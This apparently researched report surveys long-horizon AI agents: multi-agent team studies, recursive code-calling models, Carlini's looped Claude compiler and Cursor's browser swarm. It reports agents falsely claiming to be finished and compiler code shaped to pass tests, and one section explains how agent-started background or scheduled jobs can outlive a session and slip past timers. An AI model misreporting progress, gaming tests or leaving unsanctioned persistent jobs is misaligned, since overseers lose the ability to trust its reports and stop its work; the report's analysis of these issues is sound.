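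Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a $t$-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a $2t$-minute task succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes at $t$ minutes are less likely than one at $2t$ minutes. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models, the results in an older release of the data count against a falling hazard, but those in a newer release depend on how METR obtained the human times. These conclusions assume that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The same pattern could arise if human time is only a rough guide to difficulty.

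Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task, or voting across several attempts at it, will therefore help less than it would if runs were independent.

A single mistake doesn't always ruin a real task, either. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 46 long command-line tasks and gave credit for partial progress. The best model in July 2026, Grok 4.5, completed only 13 of them but averaged 0.51 out of 1. Stronger models have appeared since.

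### One agent or several on the same budget

The million-move run made at least three calls for every move, so it doesn't show whether several agents do better than one agent with the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts, and tried to match the total computation. In an *independent* team, agents worked separately and the scaffold joined their outputs without comparing them. A *centralised* team had one agent that assigned the work and checked the results, agents in a *decentralised* team debated with each other, and a *hybrid* team combined central control with direct messages between agents.

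| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% |

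The centralised team's gain on financial analysis was 80.8% in relative terms, and the losses on planning ranged from 39% to 70%. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the difference was close to zero. In the financial tasks, agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps depend on each other. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

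Errors spread most in the independent teams. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, and they report this "error amplification" as 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent teams could not catch mistakes because nothing compared their outputs, whereas the scaffold in the million-move run compared several answers to the same small question.

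Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. *MASIF* (2026), which examined errors partway through the work of agent teams, found that the agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. Apart from trivial cases, this was the main way teams got past errors.

Kim and colleagues may not have matched the budgets well. They report equal numbers of reasoning tokens, but they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralised team with almost the same success rate. Both success figures can be right only if the team used about three times as many tokens. Part of the gain on financial analysis may then come from using more tokens, and the losses on planning would look worse because they occurred despite the extra tokens.

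Teams of agents add little once a single agent is good at a task, and this was the result that held up best in the study's statistical checks. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more agents tended to make results worse. The study used models from 2025 and tested each set-up on only 20 software tasks and 20 command-line tasks.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that required combining several facts, controlling only the number of tokens spent on reasoning. One of the designs tests splitting directly because it divides the question into ordered steps and passes each worker's result to the next. At every token budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent had the best score or was statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, the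 single agent averaged 39.0% and the step-by-step team 37.6%.

Their explanation comes from information theory. If $C$ is everything a single agent has in its context and $M$ is a message written from it, $M$ can't contain more information about the right answer than $C$ does, so passing messages can lose information but not add it. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. A team that passes on the relevant parts may do better when the context is long or full of irrelevant material, which is often when people want to split a task.

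More recent models also benefit from continuing one piece of work. *Infrathon* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks that involved speeding up the software that AI systems run on. It compared one long run with the best of two or four separate runs that split the same number of GPU-hours between them. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On the smallest components, the best of four short runs did slightly better on average. The short runs all started from scratch, so the experiment measures the value of keeping earlier work. A chain of short episodes with good notes might also keep earlier work.

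Adding agents can simply use more tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents that built web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the teams grew. Splitting a task therefore seems to extend what a system can do when it allows parallel work, a cleaner context or checks on each step that take little compute. Otherwise, it mostly increases the compute used.

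### Letting the model choose the steps

Most of these experiments used a division of the task that people had worked out, or at least a fixed type of team. Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-4.1-mini had to find the division itself while multiplying two numbers of five or six digits. Some calls to the model proposed ways to break the problem into two simpler ones, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above a single agent's success rate. This is an easy case for models because multiplication has a standard division that appears many times in their training data.

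In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) studied harder tasks. A controlling agent reviews the work so far, proposes what to do next, weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and gives the chosen work to other agents. Each worker receives the task, an instruction and whichever earlier results the controller selects. The researchers designed this cycle, but the model decides how to divide the task and when to stop.

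They compared it with a simpler agent that had the same workers and call limit but chose each action in a single call. The more deliberate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models and four sets of tasks, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points. In one set, agents had up to 1,200 calls to rebuild computer programs and were scored on the average share of tests passed. With GPT-5.5, the deliberate controller scored 71.5%, the simpler agent 63.7% and OpenAI's Codex 58.0%. With Claude Opus 4.8, the deliberate controller scored 67.2% and Anthropic's Claude Code 65.5%.

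These models could therefore find useful ways to divide long tasks, a better result than untrained delegation achieved in Wang's experiment. The comparison doesn't settle how much of the gain came from using more tokens. Dahal and colleagues point out that equal numbers of calls can use different numbers of tokens. The deliberate controller kept improving as it was allowed more calls, after the simpler one had levelled off. When it was allowed only a few, it sometimes did worse than the simpler one, because it used some of them to decide what to do and had fewer left for the work.

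## Experiments with programs that the model writes

In the experiments on splitting tasks, a model had to write text for every step, so a longer task took more tokens. With code, a longer task doesn't have to take more tokens, because the model writes a few lines once and a computer can run them a million times.

The Towers of Hanoi shows how large the difference can be. This Python program prints all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks:

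```python
def move(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, goal, start)

move(20, "A", "C", "B")
```

To get 20 disks from A to C, the program moves the top 19 to B, moves the largest disk to C, and then moves the 19 onto it. It moves the 19 in the same way, and so on down to a single disk. At ten tokens per move, writing out every move would take about 10.5 million tokens, or more than 80 maximum-length replies from GPT-6 Astra. The program takes about a hundred tokens. Changing the 20 to 30 doesn't lengthen the program, but it raises the number of moves to more than a billion.

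### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers disagree about what such a program reveals about the model that wrote it. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), tested reasoning models on the Towers of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move. Their accuracy on the Towers of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point their reasoning also began to get shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a limited ability to carry out exact logical steps.

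Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the tests were at fault. Models scored zero on some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, that had no solution. In the Towers of Hanoi, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes stopped early on purpose, with one writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen therefore asked models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, while listing the moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

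In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Towers of Hanoi. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. This is good evidence against the idea that the models merely cut their answers short, since a shortened answer would still be a list of correct moves. They argued that tools, including programs, would hide the ability they wanted to measure, much as software would in an exam on integration by hand. Standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write the program without reasoning about the puzzle.

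Listing the moves tests whether a model can follow a long procedure without a slip, while writing a program tests whether it can state the procedure. Neither test shows that a model could invent a procedure for a new problem, because the puzzle is in many textbooks. The program test matters more for what a limited agent can achieve, because an agent with access to a computer doesn't have to carry out the procedure itself.

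Newer models still have trouble with long lists. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, again without letting them answer with a program. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Towers of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed that level, although it was the best of the six on SAT-type logic puzzles.

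Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain the collapse without any failure of reasoning. They gave three models an explicit rule for each move of a ten-disk puzzle and asked for the first $c$ moves. Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew. In their account, a model pays slightly wrong amounts of attention to the many similar tokens in its context. These small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum passes a threshold. In the simplest case, where errors can point in two independent directions, the formula for accuracy reduces to

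$$1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise. If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model with a constant error rate that scored 98% at 50 moves would still score about 93% at 200. An abrupt collapse can therefore come from noise that builds up gradually.

The general formula has two adjustable numbers and fitted the results well on most of the eight tasks, over about 200,000 prompts. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since other causes might produce a similar curve. Raju and Netrapalli also say that models can easily write code for all these tasks. Code avoids the noise because the computer updates the position exactly each time.

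### Programs that call a model in a loop

Printing moves requires no judgement, but many long tasks do. Someone may want to know, for example, which of several thousand questions ask for the name of a person. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combine code, which can repeat a step any number of times, with model calls, which can interpret text. Their system works as follows:

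1. The scaffold stores the user's whole input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only a description, such as the input's length and its first few characters.
2. The model writes code that looks at parts of the input, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece, often in a loop.
3. The scaffold runs the code. The results stay in variables, and the main model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
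4. The model writes more code in response, until it places an answer in a designated variable, which the scaffold returns to the user.

The recursive model in the theorems of Yang and colleagues has to write out each question individually, whereas here the main model can write a loop that submits a thousand questions. The answer can also be longer than any reply the model could write, because it comes from a variable.

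Limiting the main model does little to limit the whole system. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to a context window of 272,000, the main model has at most 136 rounds. But Zhang and colleagues note that each round can launch any number of calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four main sets of tasks. One set consists of multiple-choice questions about large collections of code, and another consists of research questions whose answers are spread over several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every line of a long list and then compare totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model must find every pair of users who meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. The main model was GPT-5, and its code called the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets where they report it.

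| Method | Code questions | Research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
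| Code without model calls (depth 0) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Code that calls a model (depth 1) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

At depth 1, the code can call only a plain model. At greater depths, the models it calls have their own Python sessions and can make further calls. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used depth 1, and a 2026 revision added greater depths.

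Much of the gain on the first two sets came from keeping the input outside the context, where code can search it. Code without model calls did nearly as well there, and OpenCode did slightly better on the research questions. The calls matter most when almost every line needs interpretation. On OOLONG, code with calls did better than GPT-5 alone, but code without them did worse because it had to guess each line's category from keywords.

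The comparison puts summaries at a disadvantage because, to save money, the researchers had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write them. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, but the rise from 0.1 to 76.0 is too large to put down to chance.

Costs were modest on average but varied a great deal between runs. The median run cost less than giving GPT-5 the input directly, while a few very long runs pushed up the average. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation $3.25. Zhang and colleagues warn of "exploding sub-call costs" and leave the problem to future work.

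### How these programs fail

The same method worked less well with the open model Qwen3-Coder. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to frequent errors in its code, which multiply when the models it calls also write code. Qwen3-Coder also tended to call a model for everything, making thousands of calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its prompt.

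One of its runs on OOLONG-Pairs used a correct method but ended in a wrong answer. The input was a list of 787 questions, each with the number of the user who had asked it. The model's code sent the questions to another model in batches of 100 for classification, found 131 users who met the condition, and built the list of 8,515 pairs. The result was stored in a variable, but the main model kept checking it and repeated the classification five times. When the scaffold prompted it for a final answer, the model wrote a new, incorrect one instead of returning the variable. The run cost $1.12.

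Wang repeated part of this study with DeepSeek and Kimi. A second level of recursion caused losses, and even one level can do harm. Both models found every hidden item in a long text when they read it directly. With code and one level of calls, DeepSeek found 85% and Kimi 90%. On OOLONG, Kimi scored 86.6% by itself and only 60.0% with the method. DeepSeek rose from zero to 42.1%, but the zero is misleading because the model had found answers and written them in the wrong format. In another run, Kimi took 20 minutes and returned the code that would print the answer, without running it.

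Wang's OOLONG inputs were at most about 65,000 tokens long, well within what these models can read at once. The method adds chances for error, and a strong model may gain little from it on inputs of that size. With GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage only above about 16,000 tokens. The length at which the method begins to help presumably rises as models get better at reading long texts.

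A model can also choose a poor way to divide the work. On LongCoT-mini, a set of reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers gave hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and the method scored higher than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject.

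Training may reduce this dependence. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 recorded runs of Qwen3-Coder on unrelated tasks. The fine-tuned model's scores on the four main sets rose by a median of 28.3%, and it worked more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

### Tool calls from code in products

Commercial agents use the same idea, for example in the scripts that Claude writes for Anthropic's workflow software. Ordinary coding agents can also search a file with code they write. When Zhang and colleagues gave the input to Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.1) as a file instead of in the prompt, its score on the code questions rose from 12.0 to 62.0 and its average cost fell from $2.03 to $1.25.

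Suppose an agent has to compare 300 invoices with the matching orders. If it requests each invoice through an ordinary tool call, all 300 go into its context. If it writes a loop that fetches each invoice, compares the totals and prints only the mismatches, perhaps three lines go into its context. The scaffold's step counter records one step, although the program has called the tool 300 times. A scaffold that needs to count or approve each tool call therefore has to do so when the running code makes the call.

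Such code is often short. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) recorded how two models solved mathematics problems using a Python session, which kept variables between pieces of code so that the models could build on earlier results. The open model GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of the problems, with an average of 137 tokens per piece. MiniMax-M2.7 ran code on 66.4%, with an average of 325 tokens. A limit on how much a model writes would hardly affect programs of this size.

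### Fixed procedures, agent loops and background jobs

The Hanoi program follows a fixed procedure. Such a program can include instructions for problems that its author foresaw, but it can't make a new plan. For example, a script that converts 10,000 files and assumes that the day comes before the month will misread the dates in any file that puts the month first. It may stop with an error or convert those dates wrongly, and someone then has to notice the mistake and rewrite the script.

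That can be the model itself, if it sees the results in a later call. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the main model can correct its code after each round. They contrast this with DisCIPL, an earlier system in which a model writes the whole program at once and can't repair it afterwards, even though the program calls other models as it runs.

A program that calls a model can't necessarily replan. A loop that has a model categorize each question and records the replies in a table still follows a fixed procedure. But if the program gives the model the goal and the results so far on every pass, then does whatever the model proposes, it is effectively an agent. It has the same structure as the agent loop described at the start, with the generated program as the scaffold. The two kinds of program may differ by only a few lines of code, but the second can respond to obstacles that nobody foresaw.

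A program can outlast the episode in which an agent started it. The scaffold normally waits for a command to finish, but an agent can also start a command in the background. The command then returns at once, while the process it started keeps running and may continue after the episode ends. A scheduled job doesn't need a running process between runs, because the operating system stores the schedule and starts a new process at each set time. Background processes and scheduled jobs can each run a fixed procedure or a full agent loop. A nightly job that calls a model with a stored goal can therefore pursue that goal for years, even though each run is short and the agent that set it up finished long ago.

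### The halting problem and time limits

No general method can check generated programs before they run and reject exactly those that would never stop. The mathematician Alan Turing showed this in 1936, and it is known as the *halting problem*.

No checker can examine any program and its input and always report correctly whether the program would stop. If one existed, someone could write a program called Contrary that takes a program's text as input and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. Contrary then loops forever if the checker reports that the program would stop, and stops if the checker reports that it would loop forever. When given its own text, Contrary would do the opposite of what the checker reports about it, so the checker would be wrong.

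The proof rules out a method that can tell for every program whether it will stop, but many particular programs are easy to check. The Hanoi program must stop, because each call inside it handles one disk fewer. Loops that call a model are harder to check, because whether "repeat until the tests pass" ever ends depends on what the model will write, and the loop's code doesn't show that.

Knowing that a program will eventually stop may not be much use. With 64 disks, the Hanoi program would take about 585,000 years to finish at a million moves per second.

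A timer avoids the need for a prediction. The scaffold or the operating system starts the program and ends it if it is still running after, say, ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest timeouts for their longest runs, most of which were slow because the code made its model calls one after another. The disadvantage is that a timer ends programs that need only another minute as well as those that are stuck.

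Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, make a similar complaint about loops that gather evidence. These loops usually stop after a set number of steps or tokens, which is too many for easy problems and too few for hard ones. Guha and colleagues propose comparing, at each step, the state reached by taking in a new piece of evidence and then tidying up the conclusions with the state reached by tidying up first. If the two states are nearly the same, more evidence is unlikely to change the result and the loop can stop. They illustrate the rule with a small mathematical example. A loop that meets the rule may still have the wrong answer. A rule like this could save effort on ordinary tasks, but a loop that never settles would still need an outside timer.

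A timer must also end every process that the program starts, because a background helper can keep running after the original process ends. The operating system can group a process with its descendants and end them together, or the scaffold can run the program in a container (an isolated environment) and shut down the whole container. The same grouping allows all the processes to be counted against one budget. Neither method stops a job that the program has added to a scheduler outside the container, or work that it has sent to another machine. To stop those, the scaffold has to prevent the program from creating them or keep a record so that someone can cancel them later.

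## Long projects built from thousands of short sessions

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. A script kept this large project going by starting one session (the usual word for an episode in coding products) after another. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and this one had to be good enough to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

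### An endless loop of new sessions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally works on a request until it has finished or has a question, and then waits for a person. Carlini's script removes the wait. Without its logging and settings, it comes to three lines:

```bash
while true; do
    claude -p "$(cat AGENT_PROMPT.md)"
done
```

The script starts a session with the instructions in a file, waits for the session to end, and starts another with the same instructions. It has no stopping condition, though one loop ended when Claude accidentally killed the program running it.

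Each of the 16 agents worked in its own container. They shared a Git repository, which stores a project's files and records every change to them. A typical session, with the newly released Claude Opus 4.6, went as follows:

1. The agent started in a fresh container, with no memory of earlier sessions, and copied the current code from the repository.
2. It chose a task, usually the "next most obvious" problem, and claimed it by adding a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.
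3. It did the work, merged in the changes that other agents had made in the meantime, uploaded the result and removed its claim.
4. The session ended and the loop started a new one.

No agent was in charge, and the agents had no means of communication other than the repository.

In two weeks they went through nearly 2,000 sessions, with 2 billion tokens of input and 140 million of output, and produced a compiler of 100,000 lines. The total cost was just under $20,000. The averages per session are

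$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ input tokens}, \qquad \frac{140{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 70{,}000 \text{ output tokens}, \qquad \frac{\$20{,}000}{2{,}000} = \$10.$$

If all 16 agents ran the whole time, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours. Since every call resends the conversation, fifty calls of 20,000 tokens each would add up to the million input tokens.

At ten tokens a line, the finished compiler's 100,000 lines come to about a million tokens, less than 1% of what the agents wrote. The rest was presumably reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced.

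### Where the long aim was kept

An average session produced 70,000 tokens and then lost its context, so the project had to be stored outside the model.

| Where it was stored | What it told a new session | Who supplied it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Prompt file | The overall goal, and to work in small pieces and keep going | Carlini |
| Code and its history | What already existed | The agents |
| Task claims | What other agents were working on | The agents |
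| Progress notes | The current state, and often which approaches had failed | The agents, on Carlini's instructions |
| Tests | What the compiler still got wrong | Mostly Carlini, using existing test suites |

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because the loop is useful only if an agent starting a new session can tell how to make progress. Tests have an advantage over notes, which can be wrong or out of date, because tests check the current code. A failing test also gives the next session a task that no earlier session had to write down.

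The tests had to account for the model's weaknesses. They printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context, and put the details in a log file the agent could search. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could see whether its latest change had broken anything. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered all the tests.

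### Sixteen agents stuck on one bug

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily share the work by each taking a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

This stopped working with the Linux kernel because the kernel is one very large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

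Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which were the majority, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the agent could move some of the selected files back to GCC and try again. If one file among 1,000 was faulty, halving the selection each time would find it in about ten rounds. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could again work in parallel. Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler handled both, so the agents also needed a method for finding such pairs.

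No one had to guide the individual sessions, but someone had to notice that they were all stuck and find a new way to divide the work. A reader quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected similarly that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding workarounds. This objection fairly limits the claim of autonomy, because although the loop ran by itself, a person kept improving the environment it ran in.

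Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, which helped, but the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. He tried hard to fix several remaining faults and only partly succeeded.

More sessions might not help at that point. Suppose each session fixes three problems and causes one. A backlog of 1,000 problems then takes 500 sessions to clear. But as the program grows, each change can break more things, and once a session causes as many problems as it fixes, more sessions will not clear the backlog.

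### What the compiler can do

The resulting compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It can also compile the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which complete the translation into a runnable program, were still unreliable. It also relies on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes and Claude's version took more than 60.

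Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and called it a "competent textbook implementation" of the sort a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. The first major change in the repository already sets out the basic architecture, so the model produced the design almost at once rather than through trial and error in the loop. Most of the later sessions extended that design.

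Lattner found nothing new in the compiler's design. The agents had no internet access, but LLVM and GCC were clearly in the model's training data, and in Lattner's view Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. The compiler is therefore weak evidence about how agents would do on projects without a good existing example.

Lattner also found design choices that seem meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite. The bug reports appear to confirm this. Such failures are a natural result of using tests to define the goal, because the goal then leaves out whatever the tests leave out. Carlini similarly warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

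### Why Cursor gave up locks and equal roles

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran larger experiments at about the same time. Lin described them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and at greater length in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026). The main test was to build a web browser from scratch.

Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, first asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan and then repeatedly told it to "keep going". The agent wrote small pieces of code well, but it lost track of the overall task and often reported success long before it had finished.

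Lin next tried a group of agents with equal roles. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so two agents couldn't write to it at once. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents working together slowed to the pace of two or three.

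Carlini's agents also claimed tasks through files, and the method worked. A likely reason is that each claim had its own file, and Git settled any conflict. An agent that failed to remove its claim blocked only one task, whereas at Cursor it could block all the other agents.

Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the delays, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

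The arrangement that Lin described in January gave agents different roles:

- *Planners* study the code and create tasks. They can start sub-planners for particular areas.
- *Workers* each complete one task, without coordinating with other workers or thinking about the whole project.
- A *judge* decides at the end of each cycle whether another is needed.

Each new cycle started afresh because agents that ran for a long time drifted from the goal or became fixed on one part of it. The code and instructions carried over, but the old conversations didn't. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that clearing the context also helps some models, because they make more mistakes when earlier ones are still in it.

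The February account describes how this design changed. Each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, so Lin tried a single lead agent that planned and supervised continuously. It had so many duties that it sometimes slept, stopped launching workers or claimed to be done. The final design kept the planners, sub-planners and workers but had no judge. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a written report that includes its concerns and any departures from the task, and the planner can then create more work. To keep their context fresh, agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and summarise the context when it fills up.

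Each of Carlini's sessions received the whole goal, while at Cursor only the root planner was responsible for it, and workers had no information about the larger system.

Lin also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Accepting a small, steady number of errors worked better, and Lin suggested a clean-up before release. Software can tolerate errors because a later session can fix them, whereas one wrong move would have ruined the million-move puzzle solution.

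### The browser and the code migration

The agents worked on the browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The system made about 1,000 recorded changes an hour at its peak and 10 million tool calls over the week, an average of about 17 a second. Lin reports that the system needed no intervention once started, but people revised the instructions as the project developed. The first version's architecture couldn't grow into a full browser, and a later run had a list of software libraries the agents were not to use.

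A second project replaced one user-interface framework, Solid, with another, React, throughout Cursor's own code. It took over three weeks and involved about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful human review when Lin wrote about it. The existing product defined much of the project's aim, because the new code had to do what the old code did.

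Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, notes in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when Cursor announced the browser, the project's automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison got the browser running. It displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly and mostly correctly, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

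The code was poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but other reviewers reached similar conclusions. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, called the result "definitely not a good browser engine". He added that two other open-source engines, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each, while Software Improvement Group counted over three million in Cursor's.

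Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment. One of its engineers told *Fortune* that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, 2026). Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that the project used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. Even 10 trillion is more than 4,000 times the number of tokens the C compiler project used.

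### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

By late 2026 there was a stronger demonstration, with a result that software could check in full. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. To *formalise* a proof is to write it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can verify each step.

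Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete formalisation of the theorem's proof in September. Dozens of agents had written 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, reports in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he compiled the code and confirmed that the proof is valid. The proof closely follows the published literature, so mathematicians learn almost nothing new about the theorem from it, but Buzzard considers it important evidence of what AI can now formalise.

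In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of work. It records how each statement depends on smaller ones and which statements are ready to prove. A researcher also directed the agents.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second run without the platform or the researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, completed a proof in 28.7 hours. The proof was a little under two million lines long, one-seventh the length of the first, and took about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first. That averages about two million tokens per agent, twice the capacity of a million-token context window, so the agents probably had to shorten or replace their contexts along the way.

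The agents kept the project's state in a Git repository and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. A database is designed to handle many simultaneous changes, which Cursor's shared file could not do. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. When 100 agents had shared one machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processor time, and somebody had to stop or restart them.

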